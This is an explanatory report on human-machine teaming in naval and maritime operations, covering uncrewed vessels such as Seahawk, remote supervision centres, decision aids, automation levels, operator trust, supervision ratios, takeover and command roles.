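# Human-machine teams at sea: command, trust and explanation in naval and maritime operations

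## How crewed ships, uncrewed vessels and AI aids work together at sea

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems that share a task and depend on each other's output. A routine example is avoiding another ship at sea: radar detects the ship, software works out where it is heading, and an officer decides whether to turn. Crews have worked this way for decades. Newer developments include vessels that sail with nobody aboard and software that suggests what an object is or what the crew should do about it.

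An uncrewed surface vessel, or USV (the US Navy writes "unmanned"), is a boat or ship with nobody aboard in normal operation. A person steers it over a communications link or its own software does, and many USVs can switch between the two. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, uses a broader term, maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), for a ship that can operate to some degree without human action, even if it has a crew. "Autonomous" describes how much the software does without people, whether or not they are aboard. An explosive boat that a pilot steers by video is uncrewed but hardly autonomous, while a ferry that docks itself is autonomous even with a full crew watching.

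### Seahawk and the carrier

The most prominent case of an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) working with warships is Seahawk, which sailed in autumn 2026 with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group, an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Seahawk is 42 metres long and weighs 145 tons, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). The American defence contractor Leidos built it to run for months without a crew or routine maintenance.

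A person gives an uncrewed vessel like Seahawk a route and marks areas it must avoid. Onboard software follows the route, tracks nearby traffic and changes course to avoid it. In a press release, Seahawk's maker, Leidos (2026), states that the vessel complies with the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, that it has followed its waypoints without GPS, and that control moves to another communications path if the main one fails. The release includes no test data for these claims. Leidos also reports 14,000 hours of "safe autonomous operation" across all its vessels and software but does not explain what it counts as safe.

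People can also steer Seahawk directly. A Navy photograph by Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, shows a sailor from Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 13 operating it in April 2026 through a "local teleoperated control system", meaning remote control from close by. Another of Plummer's photographs from the same day shows a destroyer squadron's staff taking part in the exercise from aboard the carrier. So at least in training, the USV had a specialist unit to run it and an existing warfare staff to work with. Both photographs predate the deployment, so they don't show who supervises Seahawk now or from which ship. Gassler and Trinque (2026) described the general intention in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, telling a US Senate subcommittee that crewed ships will assure command and control of uncrewed systems in combat, though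 who legally holds command of a USV is a separate question.

The public record of the deployment is thin and in places contradictory. Hung Cao, the acting Navy Secretary, announced the deployment on 14 October at an Army conference, which Vincent (2026) covered in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) says the group left San Diego in late September, but The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* says the carrier got under way on 8 October. Cao did not name the vessel, but Leidos had identified it as Seahawk in September, and an unnamed person confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times carried. Citing a Leidos release, that report also says Roosevelt personnel operated Seahawk at the summer's Rim of the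 Pacific exercise. However, Leidos's September release says the older Sea Hunter was the only vessel of its class there.

Cao's strongest claim was about firepower. He called the vessel a force multiplier and asked his audience to imagine "more guns out there". But The Maritime Executive points out that Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and was meant to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not released its present configuration. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* makes the same point about the payload. Leidos can point to another of its vessels, Ranger, which test-fired a missile in 2021. That test shows that a USV can carry a launcher, but not what Seahawk carries.

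Sources differ on whether this is an operation or an experiment. The U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) listed Seahawk and Sea Hunter as research prototypes. The Navy transferred Seahawk to the fleet at a ceremony in San Diego on 14 April 2026 (Eshleman, 2026, *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*). But in February, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commands the Pacific Fleet's surface force, had described the pairing as the start of experimentation (Breaking Defense, 2026). The analysts in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* expect mostly surveillance and perhaps electronic warfare. They note that Seahawk has long endurance but is slower than the carrier, so the group needs tactics that keep it from falling behind. They say it is also unclear whether Seahawk belongs close in or over the horizon,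 and how reliably the group can communicate with it there. The Navy did not answer the outlet's questions about what it wants to test.

### Supervision from the shore

A remote operations centre is a site ashore, or on another ship, from which people supervise or steer uncrewed vessels. In Norway, the technology firm Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen set up Massterly in 2018, and the company built a centre at Horten on the Oslofjord to monitor several commercial ships at once. They include Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre battery-powered container ship that carries fertiliser along a short stretch of the coast, and two electric vessels that the grocery distributor ASKO uses to carry lorry trailers across the fjord. Yara Birkeland entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew aboard, and the plan was to move people ashore in steps. It is therefore a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS)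 that did not start out as an uncrewed surface vessel (USV).

In such a centre, the supervisor has each ship's position, radar, cameras and machinery readings on a set of screens. Software keeps the ship on its route, and the supervisor steps in when something falls outside the plan, such as a fishing boat lying across the channel or a failing motor. The arrangement is economically attractive because one person can look after more than one ship. But a supervisor who has been watching ship A must be able to take in ship B's situation quickly and from screens alone, without the feel of the deck or the view from a window. If the link drops, the ship must be able to do something safe by itself, such as stopping or holding position.

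The US Navy's Task Force 59, set up in 2021, brings uncrewed systems and AI into the 5th Fleet's waters in the Middle East. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), it has tested, upgraded or operated more than 23 different systems.

### Advice on the bridge and in the combat information centre

In the third arrangement, the crew stays in place and uses a decision aid, which is software that classifies, predicts or recommends while a person decides. The familiar example on a merchant ship's bridge is the automatic radar plotting aid, which calculates how close another vessel will pass and when. Newer aids add cameras and image recognition, so the screen shows a label such as "sailing boat" or "buoy" beside the radar mark.

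Such advice also matters in a warship's combat information centre, which British sailors call the operations room, where the crew builds the sensor picture and fights the ship. In 2021 the Royal Navy tried two AI aids there, aboard the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster, during a live-fire missile defence exercise off Scotland. Startle monitors the air picture and alerts operators to possible threats. Sycoiea helps to identify incoming missiles and advises which weapon would best deal with them. The Royal Navy claimed that the advice came faster than an experienced operator could manage. Speed is easy to demonstrate, but it is little guide to how often the advice is right or what operators do when it is wrong.

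Much of this software applies fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand, so it is not AI in the current sense. Warships have had automatic tracking and threat ranking since the Cold War. The difference between fixed rules and learned classifiers matters to the person at the console mainly when the output looks odd. An engineer can trace a fixed rule's output to the condition that triggered it, but may not be able to do this for a classifier that learned from examples.

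### Fleets and uses in late 2026

The US Navy now has units dedicated to running uncrewed boats. *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command* (Alfaro, 2026) reports that three new divisions began work on 22 January 2026, each under a lieutenant and all under Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 3 in San Diego. Division 32 mostly uses a small boat called the global autonomous reconnaissance craft. Sailors in a new trade, robotics warfare specialist, operate and maintain it. At a Baltic exercise in June, the division played the attacker so allied crews could practise defending against uncrewed boats. Its commander, Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, says in *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026* (Keenan, 2026) that the crews' first difficulty was spotting the boat.

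Small boats make up nearly all of this fleet. A Navy captain told Fletcher, writing for Military Times, that their number grew from four to hundreds during 2025. The Navy has four medium vessels, the class Seahawk belongs to, and all are former prototypes, if the Russian site NewsInfo.Ru's *ВМС США готовят флот к непривычной работе* relays Admiral James Kilby correctly. Defense Daily's *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs* reports a plan to field 30 by the end of 2028, but no shipyard has yet delivered any of the 30.

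The war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, quickly brought several types of uncrewed vessel into use. In March the Pentagon confirmed that it had uncrewed speedboats on patrol, the first time it had acknowledged using such vessels in an active conflict, according to *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, a Reuters report in The Annapurna Express. On 8 June a Corsair, a 24-foot boat from the Texas company Saronic, recovered the two crew members of an Army helicopter off Oman. American Homefront Project (2026) describes this as the first rescue of US troops by an uncrewed vessel. Five weeks later the US military used three Corsairs as one-way attack drones against an Iranian naval base. ExecutiveGov, a trade site, relays the account of the attack and the damage claims from US Central Command, which ran the operation. None of these reports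 describes how far software or a remote pilot controlled the boats, which we would need to know to judge how they worked as part of human-machine teams.

Sources describe how the Navy cleared mines in the Strait of Hormuz better than they describe what the clearance achieved. Cao said that underwater drones had spared the Navy's minesweeping ships and their crews from Iranian attack, and that the work would have been impossible in contested water without them. The Financial Times described a mix of divers and machines, in passages that RedState, a partisan American site, quotes at length in *Robot Boats, Sonar and SEALs* (2026). Navy divers worked in small teams from inflatable craft, while robot boats and submersibles towed sonar to search the seabed. When the sonar found a likely mine, a diver usually swam up to it and placed the charge, according to a retired Navy captain. *How US used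 Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) also describes divers and drones working together. The machines took over the slow search of large areas, but divers still did much of the most dangerous step, placing the charges.

World Israel News' *Navy SEALs carried out secret operation in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that in June maritime officials still counted dozens of mines and considered the main shipping lanes unsafe, with only a southern route along Oman cleared. In August, President Trump announced that the strait was completely clear, and the head of Central Command agreed. Both accounts can be true, since they are two months apart, but the later one rests on official statements.

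Britain took a similar approach to mines. In June 2026 the Royal Navy put a new underwater mine-disposal system aboard the support ship RFA Lyme Bay, while Britain and France planned a multinational clearance operation, according to *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026).

From 2022 to 2024, Ukraine used cheap boats against Russia's larger fleet, crashing explosive-laden craft, including early versions of the Sea Baby, into Russian ships and infrastructure. Later versions are reusable and can carry rocket launchers, according to the Miami Herald. A remote pilot steers the boat using its camera feed, which is a simpler human-machine arrangement than Seahawk's.

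There have also been mishaps. In June 2025 a drone boat under tow at a California naval base received an inadvertent command that started its engine. It surged past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the operator into the water. Because nobody meant to send the command, the fault lay in how the people and the boat interacted, which a count of autonomous hours would not reveal. The Washington Times (2025) also reports that in other tests drone vessels stalled unexpectedly or ran into one another.

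### One radar contact, from echo to action

The easiest way to see how the work is divided is to follow a single contact. Suppose a USV is keeping station ten miles ahead of a carrier at night, and its radar picks up a faint echo from a small vessel.

The software first detects objects by comparing each radar echo with the background around it, because the sea itself reflects radar, and keeping the echoes that stand out. Somebody has chosen the threshold for how far an echo must stand out. If it is low, the screen fills with waves, and if it is high, small wooden boats are lost. The software then links the echoes from successive sweeps into a track, gives it a number and estimates course and speed. It can make mistakes at this stage too, such as swapping two boats whose paths cross, and an operator who notices can correct the track.

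Someone then has to identify the contact. The radar echo suggests a fishing boat. Many ships broadcast their name and position by radio, but a crew can switch the transmitter off or send false data. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Stars and Stripes (2026) that some vessels of China's maritime militia look like fishing boats on radar but are gathering intelligence. A USV helps, he explained, because it has cameras and electronic sensors as well as radar, so it can send the commander a picture. Image software may propose a label for the picture, which a person in the combat information centre accepts or changes. Judging whether the vessel is friendly, neutral or hostile is a further step that depends on context that the cameras don't provide.

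A decision aid can use the track and the label to recommend calling the vessel by radio, sending a helicopter for a closer look, or changing the carrier's route. An officer chooses one and gives the order. But the contact has also become a collision risk to the USV, whose software may carry out the whole sequence alone and turn the USV before anyone on the carrier responds.

| Stage | Warship's crew with a decision aid | USV avoiding a collision |
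|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software picks out the echo; an operator adjusts the radar | Software |
| Tracking | Software estimates course and speed; an operator corrects bad tracks | Software |
| Classification | Software proposes a label; a person confirms or changes it | Software, sometimes with a remote supervisor's help |
| Recommendation | Software ranks the contact or proposes a response | Software calculates a manoeuvre |
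| Action | An officer gives the order | Software turns the vessel; a supervisor can override |

The last row shows whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action before it happens, and *on the loop* if the machine starts the action while they watch and can stop it. The officer on the warship is in the loop, and the USV's supervisor is on the loop. Some ships' close-in guns have an automatic mode that puts the crew on the loop for weapons too, which national policy and the laws of war govern. Being on the loop is little use if the supervisor learns of the action too late to stop it, or if the link is down. The two phrases don't cover every arrangement, and engineers have developed finer scales of automation between full manual control and none.

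Both phrases also leave out the earlier rows. An officer who approves every action may be relying on a track and a label that software produced and nobody checked.

### Trust and reliance

The operator's attitude to the software matters as much as formal authority. *Trust* is an operator's belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation. *Reliance* is what the operator does with the system's advice or control. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A watch officer with thirty contacts on the screen may doubt the classifier but still use its labels because there is no time to check them all. Another may trust the classifier but check every label because standing orders require it.

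Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Suppose a classifier recognises tankers well in daylight but small boats poorly in rain. An operator with calibrated trust would rely on it for tankers in daylight and check more carefully for small boats in rain. An operator who trusted it moderately in all weathers would be badly calibrated, even if that level of trust matched the system's average performance.

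Operators can rely on a system too much or too little. *Misuse* is accepting a wrong output, as when the software labels the militia vessel a fishing boat and the operator lets it come close. *Disuse* is rejecting a correct output, as when the software flags the vessel but the operator, tired of false alarms earlier in the watch, dismisses the flag. Reducing one can easily increase the other. For example, more warnings on the screen may make operators doubt good advice along with bad.

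*Automation bias* is relying on a system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. In the example, the operator reads only the label, although the camera picture is on the next screen. The result is misuse if the label is wrong, but the same behavior does no harm and goes unnoticed when the label is right.

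## Dividing the work between people and machines

Each row in the radar example reflects a design choice. The designer had software propose the label and an officer give the order, but could have split the work differently. In *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Barton and Chuprevich (2022) argue that designers should use the machine's strengths to cover human weaknesses instead of simply adding software to an existing crew. They begin with an early-warning system in Greenland that reported incoming Soviet missiles in October 1960 with near certainty. Its operators worked out in time that it was tracking the rising moon. The system had detected a real object, but only the people had the context to decide whether an attack was plausible.

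### Stages and levels

Human-factors engineers commonly split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A team can automate one stage heavily and leave the next to a person.

Each stage can also be automated to different levels. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes the best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from fully manual work at level 1 to full computer control at level 10, where the computer acts without consulting anyone. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, which puts the person in the loop. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action,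 which puts the person on the loop.

For the night-time contact near the carrier, the choices look roughly like this:

| Stage | Little automation | Some automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | An operator searches the radar screen | Software marks likely echoes for the operator to check | Software points the sensors and maintains the tracks |
| Analysing | An operator works out what the contact is | Software proposes a label | Software labels the contact and passes the label on |
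| Deciding | An officer thinks of the options | Software recommends one | Software selects one |
| Acting | A helmsman turns the ship | Software turns it once the officer approves | Software turns it by itself |

Researchers call the combined amount of automation across stages the *degree of automation*. It rises when software takes over more of a stage or when automation moves from the early stages towards deciding and acting.

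The International Maritime Organization (IMO) uses a much coarser scale. Its four degrees, which it drew up to review its existing rules, describe a whole ship:

1. Seafarers aboard operate the ship, with some automated processes and decision support.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers aboard who can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers aboard.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

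This scale mixes up where the people are with how much the software does. A degree-three ship might have a pilot ashore with a joystick, or a supervisor who watches the software steer and rarely intervenes. Zhang and colleagues call these remote control and remote supervision, and the two roles make very different demands on a person. A ship can also change degree during a voyage, such as when a crew boards before it enters port. So a regulator can use the IMO degree to see what kind of ship to expect, but someone dividing the work still has to go through it function by function. Frizell et al. (2024), in a paper from the engineering firm BMT, consider the same problem for a warship. They expect people to keep some operational and decision-making functions even as automation spreads over the next 20 years.

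Some decisions on ordinary ships are already fully automated, though few people would call this autonomy. In March 2019, during a storm off the Norwegian coast, an automatic safety function shut down all the engines of the cruise ship Viking Sky because the lubricating oil pressure was low. The oil tanks were only 28–40% full, and the ship's rolling and pitching interrupted the supply. The ship, with more than 1,300 people aboard, dragged its anchor and stopped about one ship's length from the rocks.

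Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, suggests that the shutdown should perhaps have needed a person's approval. He argues that ruining the engines would have been better than endangering everyone aboard, and that the ship needed only another 30–40 minutes to reach sheltered water. His argument depends on whether engines starved of oil could have run that long, and he adds the caveat "if possible". But the shutdown rule could only protect the engines, and weighing them against the ship required knowing that there were rocks to leeward.

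### The cost of more automation

More automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload. It also tends to slow recovery when the automation fails and to weaken *situation awareness*, meaning a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* repeats the line about trees that gave the effect its name, "the higher they are, the further they fall".

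Porathe lists the causes that earlier psychologists identified. People who monitor a reliable system become complacent and stop watching closely. They take in information passively, whereas someone steering by hand has to use it. The system may also give them less feedback, or feedback in a less useful form. Feedback is the easiest cause for designers to fix, because the others come with the job of monitoring.

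In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), psychologists at the University of Western Australia tested the trade-off on a simulated submarine's track-management task. Participants had to follow the position and heading of contacts, classify each one, mark where it would come closest to the submarine, and dive when necessary. One group worked without automation, a second received recommended actions and carried them out themselves, and a third had software that carried out the actions for them. Late in the task the automation failed, recommending a wrong classification to the second group and making one for the third.

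Recommendations improved performance on the automated task and reduced workload, but participants did worse on the tasks they still had to do unaided. When the software acted by itself, workload also fell, and performance on the automated task was perfect by default until the failure. This group did no worse than the unaided group on the remaining tasks, on situation awareness or in returning to manual work. On those measures, handing over the whole task looked better than giving advice. A likely reason is that reading and judging each recommendation takes attention from other tasks.

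When the software failed, participants whose software acted for them were less likely to notice than those who received recommendations. Immediately afterwards, they classified contacts less accurately than people who had never had automation. Their return to manual work was otherwise unimpaired, so they seem to have kept the skill but not noticed when they needed it.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, ran a related experiment at the same university with simulated air traffic control. Software helped participants spot aircraft on conflicting paths, and when it failed to resolve a conflict, they had to resolve it themselves. Participants with the lower degree of automation did this faster. The expected penalty therefore appeared in recovery, whereas in the submarine task it appeared mainly in detection.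 Both experiments were laboratory simulations, and we cannot tell from either how large the penalty would be for a trained crew in the fourth hour of a night watch.

These results are evidence against treating it as the safe default to have software recommend and a person decide. Recommendations take up the person's attention, and the person may still accept a wrong one, as a later section discusses. If a designer lets the software act, something other than the operator's general alertness has to catch its mistakes. An independent sensor could do this, or a second person could check a sample of the classifications against the raw picture.

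### How many vessels one person can supervise

The economic case for remote operation depends heavily on this number. Robotics researchers estimate it with a quantity called fan-out, the number of vehicles that one person can keep going:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

*Neglect time* is how long a vessel can safely run without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person then spends attending to it. If a vessel can run alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of checking, the fan-out, or the number of such vessels one person can handle, is (50 + 10) / 10 = 6.

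MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed merchant ships that ran from 2012 to 2015, also planned for six ships per operator. Porathe, who led the design of its control centre, explains that each operator was to spend ten minutes "virtually onboard" each vessel and so visit every ship once an hour. A cost-benefit analysis had supported a large centre, and the final design covered about 100 ships from three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor. The six-ship figure applied to open ocean with very little traffic, and each operator would have fewer ships in busier water.

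The formula and the MUNIN figure agree because both divide an hour into ten-minute visits, which gives six. The agreement doesn't show that a ship can safely go 50 minutes without a visit, which depends on the traffic, the weather and the software. If the operator needs two extra minutes to recall each ship's situation before checking it, fan-out falls to 62/12, or just over five. If traffic cuts the neglect time to ten minutes, fan-out falls to two. Porathe himself says that the number has to stay dynamic, and jokingly says he would now choose five.

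He might be right about the break, because ten-minute visits to six ships fill the hour. Any unplanned call displaces a visit to another ship.

Suppose each of the six ships has a 5% chance of needing unplanned help in any ten-minute period, independently of the others. The chance that none needs help is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. The chance that exactly one does is 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or 23.2%. The remaining 3.3% is the chance that two or more need help in the same period, which happens about once every five hours on average. Over an eight-hour watch, the operator has roughly an 80% chance of facing this at least once.

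| Ships per operator | Chance that two or more need help in the same ten minutes | Average time between such periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 67 hours |
| 3 | 0.7% | 23 hours |
| 4 | 1.4% | 12 hours |
| 6 | 3.3% | 5 hours |

Halving the number of ships one person oversees, from six to three, cuts how often two have emergencies at once by more than three quarters. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to staffing, because a person who copes easily with the average may still face two simultaneous emergencies on most watches.

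The 5% figure is a demanding assumption, since it means each ship calls for help about every three hours and twenty minutes. At 1%, an operator with six ships would face a clash only about once in five days. Mature software on a quiet ocean might need help even less often. Assuming that calls are independent is optimistic, because fog, a satellite failure or a defect in shared software can affect several ships together. In war, an enemy who jams one vessel's link will probably try to jam the others. A centre needs to know its real call rate and how often calls cluster before it can set a ratio.

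One remedy is to let operators share ships. If three operators each look after only their own six ships, at the same 5% rate, at least one of them faces two calls at once about every hour and three quarters. If they share all 18 ships, calls outnumber operators only about once every 15 hours. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), from the Dutch research institute TNO, proposes a similar system, in which an algorithm assigns tasks so that the load matches each operator's mental capacity. The proposal assumes automation good enough that ships no longer need permanent supervision. With sharing, however, an operator may have to take over a ship that they were not following.

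A ratio of ships to operators leaves out the other staff involved. The MUNIN centre also had a supervisor who could move work between operators, a captain for difficult navigation and an engineer for machinery faults. *Human-machine interaction for unmanned surface systems*, a survey of the interfaces for 67 uncrewed craft, notes that research mostly documents the pilot, although teams probably need other roles such as a mission specialist.

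### Trials with one to six vessels

The clearest numbers come from a US Navy laboratory study, *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013), in which participants ran simulated uncrewed boats from a warship to a mission area. Most belonged to detachments that expected to deploy such boats, though many were new to the technology, and each received about half an hour of training. Participants followed waypoints, reported contacts, answered alarms and avoided collisions, while a researcher recorded whether they took the correct action at each critical event.

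Participants took the correct action 86% of the time with one boat and 65% of the time with two. In potential collisions, the rate fell from 83% to 50%. With two boats, they responded correctly to only 38% of alarms.

The researchers then redesigned the controls, combining the video with map and contact information and later adding spoken alerts. With the final version, participants running two boats took the correct action about 89% of the time overall, slightly more often than with one boat and the old display. But the new display didn't help with obstacles that radar and other sensors had missed and only the video showed. Participants still missed half of these, whereas they handled every collision problem in which the sensors also gave a cue. Osga and colleagues concluded that running several boats safely in cluttered water might still require better sensors and automatic obstacle avoidance.

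These boats could not avoid obstacles by themselves, so someone had to watch the video almost continuously. Their neglect time was close to zero, and even two boats were a heavy workload. The MUNIN ships were meant to avoid traffic by themselves, so their designers could consider six ships.

The MUNIN trials are weaker evidence for the six-ship figure than its popularity suggests. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a workstation with six screens and a dashboard for each ship. The dashboard grouped 145 pieces of information into nine panels, each with a green, yellow or red flag. The project's main hypothesis was that one operator could monitor and control six ships at once, and the researchers reported that their tests gave no reason to reject it.

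But the first two rounds of tests gave the operator one event on one ship at a time. In a third round, added in May 2015, participants faced several alarms at once, usually on more than one ship, along with distractions such as radio calls. MacKinnon and colleagues marked the result for two simultaneous events "inconclusive" because they had analysed only limited data. Participants generally set sensible priorities, but the parallel events demanded more of their attention, and the researchers accept that more complex events could overload them. According to the clash calculation, simultaneous events are the problem. The researchers did reject one hypothesis, that an operator ashore could use their system to manoeuvre a ship precisely. They attributed this mainly to the system's limited functions and the operators' unfamiliarity with how the ship handled.

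Commercial practice has moved more slowly than the concept of one person supervising several ships. The Norwegian centre that supervises Yara Birkeland and the two ASKO vessels received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two per operator that October, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. A trial with three began in February 2026. All three ships had people on the bridge, and the operator ashore, Kenneth Vestly, said that dialogue with those crews made it work. The trade site gives no figures on errors or workload. Since a crew aboard can deal with a problem immediately, the trial does not show that one person could supervise three ships without crews.

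### Taking back control

When the software reaches its limits, a person has to take over, often after hours in which nothing happened. A 2021 article in the German shipping magazine Hansa describes a disagreement over how long the handover should take: "Six seconds or six minutes?" Engineers want it to be short so that the operator can solve problems the software can't, while human-factors specialists point to the time a person needs to understand the situation. The article predicts that boredom will probably be the greater risk with a mature system, but that when an alarm sounds, the operator will have too much information to take in while trying to catch up.

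*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several of these factors in simulated interventions. Longer monitoring bored participants, but boredom had only minor effects on performance. Performance fell when participants supervised three vessels, had little time to respond, or had no decision support system. Gamers and trained navigators both brought useful skills, and neither group did better overall.

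That result is a reason to shift some attention from boredom to the time available and the number of ships, at least over the length of a simulator session. It doesn't show what happens over the "week after week" of uneventful monitoring that Hansa describes. It also isn't a case for hiring gamers, since a real emergency may call for knowledge of machinery, law and seamanship that a particular scenario doesn't test.

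The time an operator has to act depends on distance and closing speed. MacKinnon and colleagues found no reason to reject the idea that an operator could take direct control and avoid a ship four nautical miles away. At a combined speed of 24 knots, two ships that far apart would meet in ten minutes. The operator has to turn well before then, but still has minutes to act. A small fast boat that appears at half a mile would leave just over a minute at the same closing speed.

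Operators ashore also lose the feel of the ship. On a bridge, an officer notices the roll, the vibration of the engines and how the vessel responds to the rudder. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, studied this loss with four master mariners and an engineer, who worked through five scenarios in a prototype of the MUNIN centre. One participant complained that "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines". Another reported having no sense of urgency even though things happened fast. One operator missed an alarm while handling several tasks. Some alarms came too late because of how the designers had set their thresholds, and in other cases no alarm came at all.

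A trial of five people with about two hours' preparation can show how such failures happen, but not how often they would occur. A later trial with six participants gave similar evidence. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* based remote supervision on a complete ship's bridge system and still found perceptual limits, even though the components were supposedly reliable. Copying the bridge onto screens ashore does not reproduce the physical sensations of being at sea. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) expects remote operators to depend more on their technology as a result, which makes it harder for them to check it against anything else.

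A designer can reduce the danger of a late takeover by making sure that the ship never just waits for a person to act. Porathe has sketched, but not yet tested, a display for when the software detects that another ship is failing to give way. It shows the planned manoeuvre and counts down 36 seconds to it. The operator can order the manoeuvre at once or intervene. If nobody responds, or if the link fails, the ship acts anyway or goes into a safe state. The operator can therefore take over to improve on the default, but doesn't have to. The design works only if the software detects that it has a problem; otherwise, as Porathe notes, the display would not appear.

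Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and also found that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. So a division of work that looks sensible for each stage can still fail when one stage passes to the next. Whoever divides the work should specify the handover as a separate task, with a time limit, a named person and a safe action if that person is busy.

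### Whether to team at all

All this assumes that crewed and uncrewed vessels should work together, and the US Navy thinks they should. Gassler and Trinque told the Senate subcommittee that sea control "requires manned and unmanned teaming". They compared uncrewed systems with the Scouting Force of a century ago, the cruisers and destroyers that searched ahead of the battle fleet. In their plan, uncrewed vessels scout, screen, harass and wear down the enemy, and crewed warships provide the mass to finish the fight. The Navy can put medium uncrewed vessels at more risk than a new frigate. The frigate would take the missions that need a crew, and both types of ship would free destroyers for more demanding work.

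The Navy's plan divides the work by putting cheap vessels in the exposed positions while people stay further back and keep control. Its weak point is the connection between the people and the vessels, and Gassler and Trinque offered no test results to show that this connection would hold in combat.

Bryan Clark, a Hudson Institute analyst, disputes the general approach of teaming crewed and uncrewed systems. He told Janes that teaming concepts "suboptimise both the manned and unmanned components" (Fabey, *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*). He drew on wargames that the institute had analysed for the Navy. In his view, the Navy's experiments, including those of Task Force 59, had mostly used uncrewed systems as extra sensors, decoys or missile magazines for crewed units. He wants more operations that rely on uncrewed systems alone.

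His main example is stealth. An attack submarine or an F-35 fighter survives by remaining undetected. An uncrewed partner that is easier to detect can reveal the submarine or fighter, so the partner must be just as stealthy and have enough range to deploy from far away. These requirements make the partner expensive and complex. The Navy can then buy fewer of them and is less willing to lose them, so teaming removes the numbers and expendability that made uncrewed systems attractive.

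Clark's objection is strong for submarines and stealth aircraft but weaker for a carrier group, which is hard to hide anyway. He accepts that a medium uncrewed vessel could carry extra missiles for such a group. A milder version of his objection still applies, because Seahawk is slower than the carrier and an uncrewed vessel that could keep up would probably cost more.

Wargames can expose a poor concept, but their results depend on what the players assume about sensors, weapons and communications. Neither side has published a sea trial comparing a mixed force with a separate uncrewed one on the same mission. The better choice may differ by mission. When a suspicious contact near a carrier has to be cleared, a nearby crew helps because it can send a helicopter or talk to the other vessel. A destroyer alongside adds little when many cheap boats are sent against a defended harbour.

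A separate uncrewed force would still need people to plan its missions, supervise it and decide what it may attack, but they would be further away and have fewer ways to help a vessel in trouble. Its boats would therefore need longer neglect times than boats that work beside a crewed ship, and would have to maintain them under jamming, when many might need help at once. If the software can't manage that, the force would need more supervisors or have to accept losing boats that a nearby crew could have saved.

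## Deciding who commands an uncrewed vessel

On a crewed warship, the captain answers for the ship, lives aboard it and commands the people who steer it. A USV has no such person. The admiral who gives it a mission may be on a carrier, the officer responsible for it in California and the operator on another ship, while a company maintains the software. Somebody has to work out in advance which of them decides what, because there may be no time to argue once a contact appears.

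### Four roles

The *mission commander* sets the vessel's task, such as which area to search and until when. The *answerable officer*, or the master on a merchant ship, is responsible for the vessel's safety and conduct. The *operator* watches the console and steers the vessel or overrides its software. The *owner or contractor* maintains the hull and software and sometimes employs the operator.

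One person can hold several of these roles, and the division matters only when they conflict. Suppose the mission commander wants a USV to continue through a fishing fleet to stay ahead of the carrier, and the operator thinks it will hit something. A captain aboard could refuse a course that endangered the ship and explain later. The answerable officer for a USV should have the same power, but may be asleep in another time zone. The operator therefore needs standing authority to slow or stop the vessel without asking anyone.

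The US Navy splits these roles between two chains of command. The first prepares the vessels and, according to Gassler and Trinque, consists of the type commander (the admiral who mans, trains and equips all ships of one kind), Surface Development Group One and the USV squadrons. The second uses them. Once a USV joins a carrier strike group, the group's admiral or a subordinate warfare commander would normally set its tasks.

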